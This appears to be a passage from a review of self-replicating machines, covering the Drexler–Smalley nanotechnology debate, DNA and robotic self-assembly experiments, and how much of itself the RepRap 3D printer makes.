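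In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody needs free-living replicators. A desktop factory can be fixed in place, run on purified chemicals that don't occur in nature, and take its instructions from outside. It can still make more factories like itself, so capacity can grow exponentially without any machine that can survive on its own. Such a factory replicates in the ordinary engineering sense, but it deliberately has low closure of materials and information, much as Ellery would keep his lunar factory short of salt. Phoenix and Drexler conceded that somebody could build a free-living replicator on purpose, with great difficulty and for little benefit. They were more worried about factories that could make weapons quickly and cheaply.

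### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between him and Drexler. Both had something at stake. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology and feared that talk of grey goo would turn the public against it. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare people for advanced technology.

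Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves about ten atoms at once, and a machine would need a finger to control each one. Ten fingers wouldn't fit, because they are made of atoms too. In a line that the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Drexler answered that an assembler holds a whole molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another. Enzymes also guide reactions without a finger for each atom. These points refute the objection as Smalley first put it, but his misunderstanding was partly excusable. Drexler wrote in 2003 that he had never proposed handling individual atoms, yet *Engines of Creation* describes an arm that moves pieces into place "atom by atom (or group by group)".

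The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released. For an assembler to work, the piece must bond more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, or the tool must be able to break its own bond. One of Drexler's designs, illustrated in Baum's article, uses a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms. The tool pushes them into a double bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding the atoms to the tool, and pulls away to break the other. Only experiments can show whether this works for a particular tool and surface. But a single success would refute the claim that it can never work, and a Japanese group had already picked up and put down single silicon atoms earlier in 2003.

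Smalley's main objection in the letters was that an assembler using something like an enzyme would need liquid water, and could then make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". It couldn't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knows. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and the atoms around the reaction site could perform some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, partly by depositing them from hot gases.

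Smalley was wrong that controlled chemistry always requires water. Even some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents, as Alexander Klibanov showed in the 1980s. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist who would endorse this part of Smalley's argument. But Drexler's own examples came from bulk chemistry. Knowing how to coat a surface with diamond is not enough to add two carbon atoms at one chosen place.

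Smalley made his best objection in the last letter of the exchange, so Drexler had no chance to answer it there. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, but usually the wrong one. As molecules react, all their atoms shift, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler had suggested changing the molecules, their positions or the product if a reaction goes wrong. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would be reliable.

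Only experiments and detailed calculations of particular reactions can settle this. Drexler argued from the theory of reaction rates that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer. That may be true of some reactions, but a factory that copies itself needs enough of them to make all its parts, and the reactions that can make a stiff rod may not be enough to make a motor.

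Smalley also asked how an assembler would notice damage and correct its mistakes. Drexler answered that computers, spare parts and ordinary factory methods would handle both. That answer is reasonable for a factory that someone has already designed, but it is untested at the molecular scale. Smalley ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of scaring children with stories of nanobots.

### The 2006 review

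Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Congress requested one as part of an assessment of the government's nanotechnology programme, and the National Research Council published it in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee heard from experts at a workshop in February 2005. It considered simple self-assembly, in which molecules come together without an arm to place them, separately from the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed.

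Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later looked into the risks of the technology, describes the four pages on Drexler's proposal in *A Matter of Size* as inconclusive. The committee identified no specific error in his calculations, but it didn't accept them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do, because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency. A replication time of an hour depends on these quantities. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The report supports neither Smalley's view that assemblers are impossible nor Drexler's confidence in their performance.

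The committee also found no clear path to the technology. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix (2005) listed several possible routes and said that further study would be needed to choose between them. He had presented an earlier version of the paper to the committee. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy notes, though, that the Royal Society gave the subject only two pages and seems to have been considering the older idea of roaming assemblers.

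Most of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that soft, protein-like machines could ever build hard ones, as the third step of Drexler's 1981 plan requires.

### Atoms placed by probe tips

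Most experiments on placing atoms use a scanning probe microscope, which moves a very sharp tip across a surface. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki 2024), a sympathetic review by a student who wanted to repeat some of the experiments, traces this work back to 1990. That year, Don Eigler of IBM and a colleague spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 K, a few degrees above absolute zero. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so the experiment showed that a tip can position atoms but not that it can build something solid with them.

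The Japanese experiment of 2003 is more relevant because silicon atoms form strong bonds. The group used mechanical force to remove a chosen atom from a silicon crystal and to put one back. They supplied a clean crystal, a vacuum, a temperature of 78 K and a full-sized microscope. In 2016, a group in the Netherlands made a rewritable memory of about a kilobyte by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms on copper. This required thousands of accurate movements, but the memory was flat and the atoms were already on the surface.

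Building upwards is much harder because the tip has to pick up a fresh piece each time and return to its original shape after every placement. In a 2008 paper, Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but it was a computer study, and Rintamaki found no published experiment that followed it up. Two papers from 2021 and 2023 on picking up and depositing single atoms were also theoretical. Rintamaki lists four later milestones: a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. As of 2024, nobody had made a motor in this way.

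Speed is also a serious problem. A probe microscope's tip that placed one atom a second would take 32 years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's 1986 replicator, and more than 10^18 years to build a kilogram of carbon, roughly what a small microscope might weigh. Probe microscopes can test whether a reaction works, but they can't become self-replicating factories unless someone also shrinks the machinery behind the tip.

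### DNA structures that copy themselves

Replication on this scale has gone further with DNA, whose strands pair with matching strands in water without an arm to place them. Wang, Sha and colleagues (2011), in *Self-replication of information-bearing nanoscale patterns*, made small DNA tiles that stick to matching tiles. A row of seven tiles bound seven matching tiles, which joined into a complementary row. That row served as the template for a third, with the same pattern as the first. The team supplied all the tiles ready-made.

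He, Sha and colleagues achieved sustained exponential growth with larger pieces of folded DNA (*Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts*, 2017). Each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light multiplied the number of copies by an average of 1.93, and 24 cycles produced more than 7 million. When the team mixed two types, the acidity of the water determined which multiplied faster. The exponential growth shows that the copies could make copies, as NASA's fertility test required, but the rafts copy only the pattern in which they are joined. In von Neumann's terms, they have a copier but no constructor, because nothing uses the pattern as instructions for building something else.

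Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots*, came closer to an assembler. Their robot, about 100 nanometres in size, grips separate DNA parts, folds to align them, and holds them while ultraviolet light welds them together. It then releases the product and returns to its starting shape. It can also build a copy of itself that works in the same way. Each part is prefabricated and contains many thousands of atoms, and the team supplied the parts, the temperature changes and the light.

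## Laboratory machines that assemble copies from prepared parts

The DNA robot of 2023 builds its copy from parts that chemists have already made. Larger machines have done much the same since the 1950s, beginning with wooden blocks and model trains. All of them work in something like von Neumann's sea of parts, where finished components are readily available. They differ in how complicated the components are and how much people guide the assembly.

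### Wooden blocks and model trains

In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger published a self-reproducing system made of two kinds of wooden block. As *From Idea to Reality* describes it, the blocks, A and B, could hook together as AB or BA. They lay in a channel too low for them to pass one another, and the experimenter shook the channel from side to side. Loose blocks bumped into each other without linking. But if the channel contained one AB pair, the blocks that hit it tilted into position and hooked together to form more AB pairs. Starting with a BA pair instead produced only BA pairs.

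The first pair therefore determined what the others would be, although it passed on only one bit of information. Shaking supplied the energy, and the shapes of the blocks and the channel largely controlled how the blocks joined. Penrose wanted to know how simple the first living things could have been, so parts without motors or electronics suited his purpose. His later models copied longer chains in a way inspired by DNA.

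Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College in New York, demonstrated self-replication with a model railway in 1958. Two types of car ran around an oval track with several sidings. The A cars carried instructions, in machinery inspired by punched cards. The B cars could sense passing cars and switch the points. An "organism" consisted of an A car with a B car behind it, parked on a siding. It diverted a passing loose car of each type onto the next siding, where the two formed a second organism.

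Nobody had to steer the cars, but every A car already contained the instructions, so the organism didn't have to copy them. Jacobson described one version that would copy the instructions and another in which an organism could have several offspring, but he didn't build either. If each organism can have only one offspring, the number of organisms grows by just one per generation.

### Robots that follow lines

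In the early 2000s, Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built several robots that assembled copies of themselves. People operated the early ones by remote control. In 2003, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian presented one that needed no operator, which they believed was the first of its kind (*An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*).

The robot has four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. In the procedure reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, the parts for the copy lie at known places on a two-by-three-metre surface, with the controller already at the assembly spot. The robot follows a blue line to the right tread, grips it, follows another line to the silver patch that marks the assembly spot, and pushes the tread onto the controller. It then fetches the left tread and the gripper in the same way. Magnets and shaped blocks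 help the parts line up. Building a copy takes 135 seconds. The new robot switches itself on 20 seconds later, follows the line to the starting point and starts building another copy.

The group ran more than 20 trials and saw slight gripping errors in a few, when a subsystem was out of place. The copies could complete the whole process themselves, so the robot passed the fertility test that NASA's team recommended in 1980. This is good evidence that a machine can assemble a working copy of itself unsupervised, as long as somebody has laid out the parts.

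According to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, the copy's controller comes with the same program already on it, so the robot doesn't have to copy it, whereas in NASA's proposed demonstration the parent would have copied its own software onto a diskette for the new robot.

The group then attempted harder versions of the task. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, described a robot that assembles six subsystems in an only partly structured environment. Eno, Mace and colleagues (2007), in *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control*, described a self-replicating robot with no computer. A robot with no microprocessor would be much easier for a factory on the Moon to make. For the same reason, Suthakorn had hoped to replace programmable chips with a mechanical code and simple transistor circuits. The group set this as a student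 project in 2003, using Lego and codes of 10 to 100 bits. Ellery later proposed vacuum tubes to solve the same problem.

### Strings that form from random parts

Saul Griffith, a doctoral student at MIT, built a system that didn't need its parts laid out neatly. The parts, small blocks with hooks, sensors and electronics, drifted at random on an air table, which works like an air-hockey table. His thesis, *Growing machines*, reports that the blocks didn't join up until someone added a string of them to be copied. The string then collected matching blocks until they formed a second string with the same sequence. Blocks of the wrong type didn't stay attached, because the electronics in each block checked its neighbours. Griffith and two colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2005.

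Freitas and Merkle place Griffith's work in the tradition of Penrose's blocks because he was looking for the minimum logic that replication requires. His strings, like the DNA rafts of 2017, copy information but don't build anything with it. Suthakorn's robot, by contrast, builds a body but doesn't copy its program.

Griffith proposed reproducing solid shapes by copying a string of tiles and then folding the copy. He showed that a string of square tiles, joined at the corners, can fold into any flat shape made of square pixels, and he folded strings of magnetic tiles into the letters "MIT". A similar construction works in three dimensions, and Griffith concluded that four kinds of tile, each with seven possible states, would be enough to reproduce any solid shape this way. He demonstrated the copying and the folding with different hardware, and nobody has yet shown one system doing both.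 A folded shape is also not necessarily a working machine.

### Cubes that stack themselves

In 2005, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams described cube robots from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. Each cube has two halves that a motor can swivel against each other, and electromagnets that hold it to other cubes. To build a copy, a tower of four cubes bends over, picks up a cube from a feeding point and sets it down, then adds more on top. The Engineer reported that the new robot helps to complete itself. This is necessary because the parent can't reach over a tower as tall as itself. The process takes about two and a half minutes, and people only have to restock the feeding points.

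Each cube comes with its motor, electromagnets and processor already installed. In Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, Lipson responded to people who doubt that this is self-replication by saying that self-replication is a matter of degree. He pointed out that some viruses can reproduce only in very specific environments, while mammals are less restricted.

### Clusters of frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, found that clusters of living cells can also assemble copies. They took stem cells from frog embryos and let them stick together into balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. The team put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells, and the swimming balls pushed some of these cells into heaps. Within five days, heaps of at least 50 cells could turn into new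 swimming balls. The team then moved the new balls to another dish of loose cells, where they could make heaps of their own. No new balls formed in dishes that had no swimming balls to begin with.

Each round took a week. In four of the five trials the balls reproduced for only one generation, and in the fifth for two. Each generation had fewer and smaller balls than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. The team then used a computer simulation to search for a better starting shape and found a C, which scoops up more cells. C-shaped clusters kept the process going for up to four generations, but the team had to sculpt them by hand. Their offspring were round, so the improvement was not inherited, whereas von Neumann wanted a self-reproducing machine to be able to pass on changes.

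Once the loose cells are in a heap, they stick together and grow hairs without further help, using food stored in the egg. Some developmental biologists therefore object that the clusters are ordinary embryonic tissue, which they call an animal cap, and are neither robots nor engineered. Douglas Blackiston, one of the experimenters, agrees in *Biological Robots* that this position "has merit" but considers it too narrow.

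Kriegman and colleagues simulated replicating clusters that accidentally closed electrical circuits as they swam, and forecast that the number of lights switched on would grow with the square of time. This is much slower than exponential growth, so the forecast doesn't show their suggestion that replicating clusters could provide "exponential utility" by doing useful jobs as they multiply.

### MIT's robots made of building blocks

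Neil Gershenfeld's group at MIT wants construction robots that can multiply when a job is large. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit using a cube built from small lattice blocks called voxels. Doubling the length of the cube's sides requires eight times as many voxels and doubles the average trip, so one robot takes about 16 times as long to build it. With twice as many robots, the job takes only about eight times as long. It can therefore be faster for a robot to stop building and first make another robot, or a bigger one, and the group wrote software that calculates when to do so.

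The robots are made of voxels too, some of which contain motors or a processor and battery. The team built the voxels and a robot, but the robot copied itself only in simulation because the magnetic joints between voxels were too weak for it to build a physical copy. Gershenfeld told MIT News, in *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*, that the group was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot makes another that walks away.

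In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld describe a robot that built a physical copy of itself by soldering modules together. Each robot is a chain of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person hands the modules to the parent one at a time, and a central computer plans the movements. The parent stacks each module on the previous one, and small heaters melt the solder between them. Each joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so a robot's seven joints take about 42 minutes. When the parent can no longer reach the next position, the unfinished robot moves to bring that position within reach, much as Zykov's cubes do.

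The two robots then built a short beam that could carry the weight of one of them. But when the team had a robot walk back and forth along a row of voxels, it failed 7.1% of the time, mostly because it couldn't detect when a step had gone wrong. If that is the failure rate per step, a robot has less than a 50% chance of taking ten steps without a failure. A swarm that replicated without supervision would need a much lower failure rate.

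### Columbia's robots that grow

Lipson has since moved to Columbia University, where his group works on robots that absorb parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) gives this process its name and sets two rules for it. The robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

The basic part is a motorised bar 28 cm long that can stretch to 43 cm, with a magnet at each end that connects at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope.

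An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The team made 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron, during which it flattened the carpet and moved and tilted an obstacle that the robot leaned on. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

The team also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random, and no tetrahedron formed. Wyder and colleagues conclude from the operator's success that more runs would eventually have produced one, and that the bars could "grow" even if they acted randomly. That may be true, but we don't know how long it would take.

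Two further experiments bear more directly on self-replication. In one, a robot replaced a bar that had lost power. It attached itself to a spare and dropped the dead bar, which rolled down the slope. It then put the spare where the dead bar had been. This is a simple form of the automated repair that NASA's lunar factory would have needed, although the operator had to identify the fault and find the spare.

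In the other experiment, a finished robot stood on a raised platform and reached down through a slot with its walking stick. It lifted a triangle and a star that had joined together below, so that they could close into a tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to find a suitable arrangement, and then succeeded in three out of ten attempts. The new robot wasn't quite a copy, because it had six bars and its parent had seven. It would have had to find a walking stick before it could help another robot in the same way.

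### Columbia's budding robots

In October 2026 the same laboratory produced complete copies. The robots in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) consist of identical modules, each made of two hollow triangular segments connected by two joints. Each module contains two motors, a battery and a microcontroller, and has five magnets at each end. Three modules make a "trilobite", and five make a "seal" with rear flippers.

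To make a copy, the parent collects as many spare modules as it has of its own. An operator watches the robot and steers it with three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right. When the robot gets close enough to a spare module, the magnets snap together. The robot can't detect whether the connection has formed, so the operator judges by eye. The new modules stay flat until the parent has them all, and then fold into the shape of the new robot while still attached. The operator then starts a programmed sequence in which parent and copy push and twist against each other until the magnets between them separate.

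Zhang and colleagues summarise the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

O stands for the parent's original modules, E for the spare ones, and R for a robot made from the modules in brackets. The parent keeps all its original modules and the copy consists entirely of new ones, so they call the process budding rather than splitting. They also require both robots to have the same pattern of connections. They note that this doesn't prove the copy is complete, because the flat modules have the same pattern before folding. The operator therefore drove the new robot through a few turns to show that it worked.

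The trilobite and the seal each produced one copy. A single success shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails, and the earlier tetrahedron experiment failed seven times out of ten even after the team had improved it. Zhang and colleagues recorded how long the collection took but don't report it. No copy has yet made a copy of its own. The copies have all the hardware they need, so this may only require someone to try, but Suthakorn's robots had already done this more than 20 years earlier, without an operator.

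The main advance is flexibility, since one kind of module can form two different bodies that both reproduce. Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that their workspace has no special structure. The modules lay scattered on the floor, with no painted lines or feeding points, but the operator guided the robot using sight and judgement. The group next wants the robot to guide itself with its own sensors.

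The later demonstrations in which a machine or cluster built a whole new body compare as follows:

| Demonstration | What went into each copy | Steering | Generations shown | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suthakorn and colleagues, 2003 | 4 subsystems | Robot's program and painted lines | At least 2 | 135 seconds |
| Zykov and colleagues, 2005 | 4 cubes | Program in the cubes | 1 | About 2.5 minutes |
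| Kriegman and colleagues, 2021 | At least 50 living cells | None; people moved the offspring | 1–2, or up to 4 from C-shaped clusters | About a week |
| Smith and colleagues, 2024 | 8 modules | Central computer; a person fed in modules | 1 | At least 42 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 3 or 5 modules | A person | 1 | Not reported |

### Complexity in the parts and in the assembly

Jacobson remarked in 1958 that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while models like his were "simple assemblies of complex parts". Lee, Chirikjian and their colleagues introduced a measure of this contrast, the degree of self-replication, which divides the complexity of the whole machine by that of its most complicated part. A high degree means that most of the complexity comes from the assembly, while a degree close to 1 means that one part was already almost as complicated as the finished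 machine.

Columbia's seal is an easy case because its five modules are identical. If each has complexity *c*, the degree is

5*c* ÷ *c* = 5

*c* cancels out, so the answer is the same whether a module is a wooden block or a supercomputer. By this measure, a robot made of 50 such modules would score 50, although the modules would be no easier to make.

Suthakorn's robot has four unequal parts. If they were equally complicated, the degree would be 4. But the controller contains the microprocessor, and if it is, say, ten times as complicated as each of the others, the degree is

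(10 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.3

Most of the complexity was then in a single part before the robot started work. The seal scores higher, even though a person steered it, because the measure does not include control.

The seal's degree could be much higher if the parent also built the modules. Each module contains at least 16 components: two frames, two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and ten magnets. A seal has at least 80 components, so if each counts as equally complex, a parent that started with loose components would have a degree of 80. But it would need something like hands to fit a motor into a frame and connect the wires, and it would have to copy the hands too. The motors and microcontrollers would still come from a factory.

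Counting components also sometimes understates the work involved. Chirikjian gives the example of a gearbox, which takes precise assembly and can do something that a pile of gears can't.

Chirikjian treats the disorder of the parts as a separate difficulty and measures it by entropy. If a part is equally likely to be in any of *n* positions, its entropy is log₂ *n* bits. Suppose a part can lie anywhere on a surface of two by three metres, and the robot must measure its position to the nearest centimetre and its angle to the nearest 10 degrees. There are 200 × 300 × 36, or about 2.2 million, possibilities, so the entropy is 21 bits. For Suthakorn's robot the entropy is close to zero, because people always put the parts in the same places. Many of these robots use magnets, partly because magnets also reduce the entropy. If they pull a part into line from farther away, so that the nearest 5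 cm and 30 degrees are good enough, the entropy falls to 15 bits.

Lipson and Bryant Adams proposed a different measure, which accounts for how likely a copy is to appear in the same surroundings without an original. Griffith's strings and the frog clusters do well on this measure, because nothing formed until there was something to copy. Wyder's bars do less well in the early stages, because the joined triangle and star that later folds into a tetrahedron appeared in 44% of the simulation's random runs.

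### Where the parts come from

These experiments show that a machine can assemble a working copy of itself from a few finished modules, and in Suthakorn's experiment the copy can do the same. But none of the robots made any of its own parts, so the experiments provide no evidence about manufacturing.

Suthakorn's robot needs 135 seconds to make a copy, which starts up 20 seconds later. If every robot had its own track and supply of parts, the population could double about every 155 seconds and grow from one to 1,024 in less than half an hour. That would take 4,092 subsystems, each with its motors or electronics already inside, and people would have to set out half of them in the last two and a half minutes. In practice, the number of robots could grow only as fast as people or other machines produced the subsystems.

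Cost grows in the same way. Wyder and colleagues put the materials for one of their bars at more than $200, so a tetrahedron costs at least $1,200 and a thousand of them at least $1.2 million. Mass production would make the bars cheaper, but it would happen in an ordinary factory, which the robots don't copy. The RepRap printer has the opposite limitation: it makes many of its own parts, but people have to assemble them.

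## RepRap, a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, announced the RepRap project online in February 2004. The name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper", and rapid prototyping is an older term for 3D printing. Thousands of people built the printer at home, so there are figures for how a partly self-copying machine spread.

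### How it prints

RepRap builds objects out of thin layers of melted plastic. Jones and colleagues, a group that included Bowyer, describe the process:

1. Software cuts a digital model of the object into horizontal slices. For each slice it works out a path that draws the outline and fills it with zigzags.
2. A motor grips a plastic filament 3 mm thick and pushes it into a heated brass nozzle.
3. The melted plastic comes out through a hole 0.5 mm wide while other motors move the nozzle along the path.
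4. The platform drops by the height of one layer, and the next layer welds itself to the one below.

Bowyer chose this process because he thought a machine could eventually make most of the equipment it needs. He ruled out printers that use lasers or inkjet heads, since a RepRap was unlikely to be able to make either. Cutting parts from solid blocks would have required a heavy base to withstand the cutting forces. A printer barely pushes on its work, so steel rods and plastic brackets are strong enough for its frame.

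The plastic took longer to get right. The first one melted at only 60 °C, but it was sticky and too flexible for machine parts. The second, ABS, was stiffer but shrank as it cooled, so large parts curled up from the platform. Commercial printers prevented this by printing inside an oven at about 70 °C. The RepRap team got the same result with a roasting bag full of hot air from a hair dryer, but the bag kept tangling in the mechanism. The team solved the problem by switching to polylactic acid (PLA), which hardly shrinks. PLA is made from plant starch, so an owner with a small crop could in principle grow the printer's feedstock.

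### Flowers and insects

In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) argued that much of the difficulty of building a self-replicating machine comes from requiring it to assemble itself as well as make its parts. Viruses leave half of this work to the cells they infect. Bowyer wanted to leave assembly to people and reward them for it, as flowering plants reward insects with nectar for carrying their pollen. A RepRap would make coat hooks, combs and other useful goods for its owner, who would help it reproduce.

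Jones and colleagues add that nearly every living thing depends on other species. A machine on the Moon may have to manage without help, but they see no reason why one on Earth should. Machines can make accurate parts tirelessly but are clumsy at handling them, while people are good with their hands. Jones and colleagues answer the objection that a machine which needs help isn't really reproducing by quoting Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872): "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover."

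The comparison also shaped the project's licence. Bowyer reasoned that a plant would spread more slowly if copying its genes required payment, so he gave the designs away. Anyone could build or sell the machine, but people who distributed improved versions had to publish their changes. He believed no company would want to sell such a printer anyway. If one charged €1,000, a customer could sell copies for €900, the next buyers could sell theirs for €800, and the price would fall until it covered only the materials.

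Bowyer used plastic combs to illustrate the power of copying. A moulding machine makes 10,000 combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. If a RepRap and all its copies each make one comb and one new copy a day, there will be 2^18, or about 262,000, machines after 18 days, and together they will make more combs a day than the moulding machine. The comparison is lopsided because those printers would cost nearly £79 million at £300 each, roughly what the first copy cost, and a comb maker could buy many moulding machines with that money.

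The flower comparison has a weakness too. A bee picks up pollen while feeding, so it helps the plant with almost no extra effort. A RepRap owner can print coat hooks for years without ever making another printer. To copy the machine, the owner has to buy motors and electronics and give up some of the reward, because the printer can't make anything else while it prints parts for the copy.

### The first copy and its descendants

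In September 2006 a RepRap prototype printed the first part for a machine of its own kind, a bracket that holds a nut in place. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) credits the print to Vik Olliver, a volunteer in New Zealand. Edward Sells was Bowyer's doctoral student and designed the mechanical parts of Darwin, the first full version of the printer. The team built a Darwin in May 2007 with plastic parts made on a commercial machine.

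A Darwin then printed all the plastic parts for another except a drive-belt tensioner. Olliver assembled the copy, which printed the missing tensioner for itself in about 20 minutes, finishing at 14:00 UTC on 29 May 2008 at the University of Bath. According to Sells, the parts took about 100 hours to print and the machine about 20 hours to assemble, at a total cost of about £300.

Printing one tensioner is not enough to pass NASA's fertility test, but owners were soon printing full sets of the printable parts for one another. In November 2008 Wade Bortz, a Canadian, sold the first set to two people in Toronto for a case of beer.

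Jones and colleagues report that the first copy was as accurate as its parent. Errors don't have to build up over generations, because the builder can adjust each new machine with screws, as engineers do with ordinary machine tools. The printer can't make the callipers the builder uses to measure the machine, so the accuracy of later generations depends partly on bought instruments and human skill.

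The second version, Mendel, weighed 7 kg instead of 14 and could print larger objects. Its materials cost about €350, compared with €500 for Darwin. Users published many further designs, including a simpler Mendel by the Czech developer Josef Průša. The list of parts that owners had to buy grew, although Bowyer had predicted that this kind of evolution would gradually shorten it. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) describes how designers replaced awkward frames of threaded rod with aluminium bars or large cut sheets, which were cheap, stiff and easy to line up. The designers of some later models abandoned self-copying.

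### How much of itself it makes

The project's website says in RepRap's *About* that the machine can make 70% of its own parts, but not what it counts as a part. Sells made a detailed count from Darwin's parts list. He counted every separate object as one part, so a washer is one part, and so is a complete motor or circuit board. On this basis Darwin made 13% of its parts. Nuts, bolts, washers and other fasteners were 73% of the total, and leaving them out gives

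13 ÷ (100 − 73) = 48%

Sells preferred the second figure because each joint needs at least eight fastener pieces, most of which glue could replace. Giving both figures is reasonable, but a glued printer would make no more of its own parts than a bolted one, and it would still need glue from an outside supplier.

Jones and colleagues took the 48% and 13% in their published paper from Sells, so the paper doesn't confirm them independently. The paper also gives 48% for Mendel excluding fasteners, or 57% if the owner replaces the rolling bearings with plain ones. In a 2014 TechRadar interview, *The 3D printers that print themselves*, Bowyer put the split between printed and bought parts at "about 50/50".

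In *Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies* (2017), Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Bristol give a lower share of 38% for both Mendel and a smaller model, Huxley, also excluding fasteners. The gap may come from differences in the machine versions or in the rules for what counts as one part.

Those rules matter most for electronics. If a printer has 100 parts besides fasteners and prints 48 of them, its printed share is 48%. If five of the other parts are circuit boards with 40 components each, counting the components separately raises the total to 295 parts and lowers the printed share to 16%.

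Sells thought a redesigned Darwin could reach 67% within about a year. It would print its own springs, gears and platform, and glue would replace most of the fasteners. Sells expected it to reach 94% with three more print heads, for resin, flexible plastic and a conductive metal alloy. But each print head would be another device to copy, and the remaining 6% would include the motors, the heating element and some of the electronics. Bowyer's estimate five years later suggests neither forecast came true for ordinary RepRaps.

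Students at Bristol got further with Bertha, a machine they built in 2016 that could cut fibreboard as well as print. They made its frame from fibreboard, and it reached 73%, not counting fasteners. They bought the cutting tool. Goudswaard and colleagues conclude that a RepRap should concentrate on parts that its owner can't buy nearby.

de Bruijn, in *The Viability of Open Design*, gives the highest share, "almost 90%" of the really important mechanical parts. That depends on his judgement of which parts are important.

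| Source | Machine | Self-made share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells | Darwin | 13% | All parts; a motor or circuit board counts as one |
| Sells | Darwin | 48% | The same count without fasteners |
| Sells | Improved Darwin | 67%, later 94% | Forecasts, without most fasteners |
| Jones and colleagues | Mendel | 48%, or 57% with plain bearings | No fasteners |
| Goudswaard and colleagues | Huxley and Mendel | 38% | No fasteners |
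| Goudswaard and colleagues | Bertha | 73% | No fasteners; includes parts cut from fibreboard |
| RepRap | Not specified | 70% | Not stated |
| de Bruijn | Not specified | Almost 90% | "Really important" mechanical parts |

The website's 70% is close to Sells's first forecast and to Bertha's share, but neither describes a standard RepRap. The 70% figure has no parts list to support it, so it is weaker evidence than the counts of 38 to 48%.

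These percentages are all by part count. Jones and colleagues also give the volume of the printed parts, which allows a rough estimate of their share by mass. Mendel's printed parts total 1,110 millilitres. PLA weighs about 1.25 grams per millilitre, so they weigh at most 1.4 kg, or 20% of the machine. The same calculation gives about 11% for Darwin. The share by mass nearly doubled from Darwin to Mendel, mainly because the rest of the machine became lighter, while the share by part count didn't change.

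The printed parts made up an even smaller share of the cost, 2 to 4%. In 2016, according to Hackaday, a set cost $10 to $20 and a complete home-built printer about $500.

### How fast the population grew

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps, all with plastic parts from commercial printers. In a draft from October 2009, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 2,500 machines after a year and a half. The published version of the paper gives about 4,500 after two and a half years. If the estimates are 12 months apart, the doubling time is

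12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(4,500 ÷ 2,500) = 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.588 ≈ 14 months

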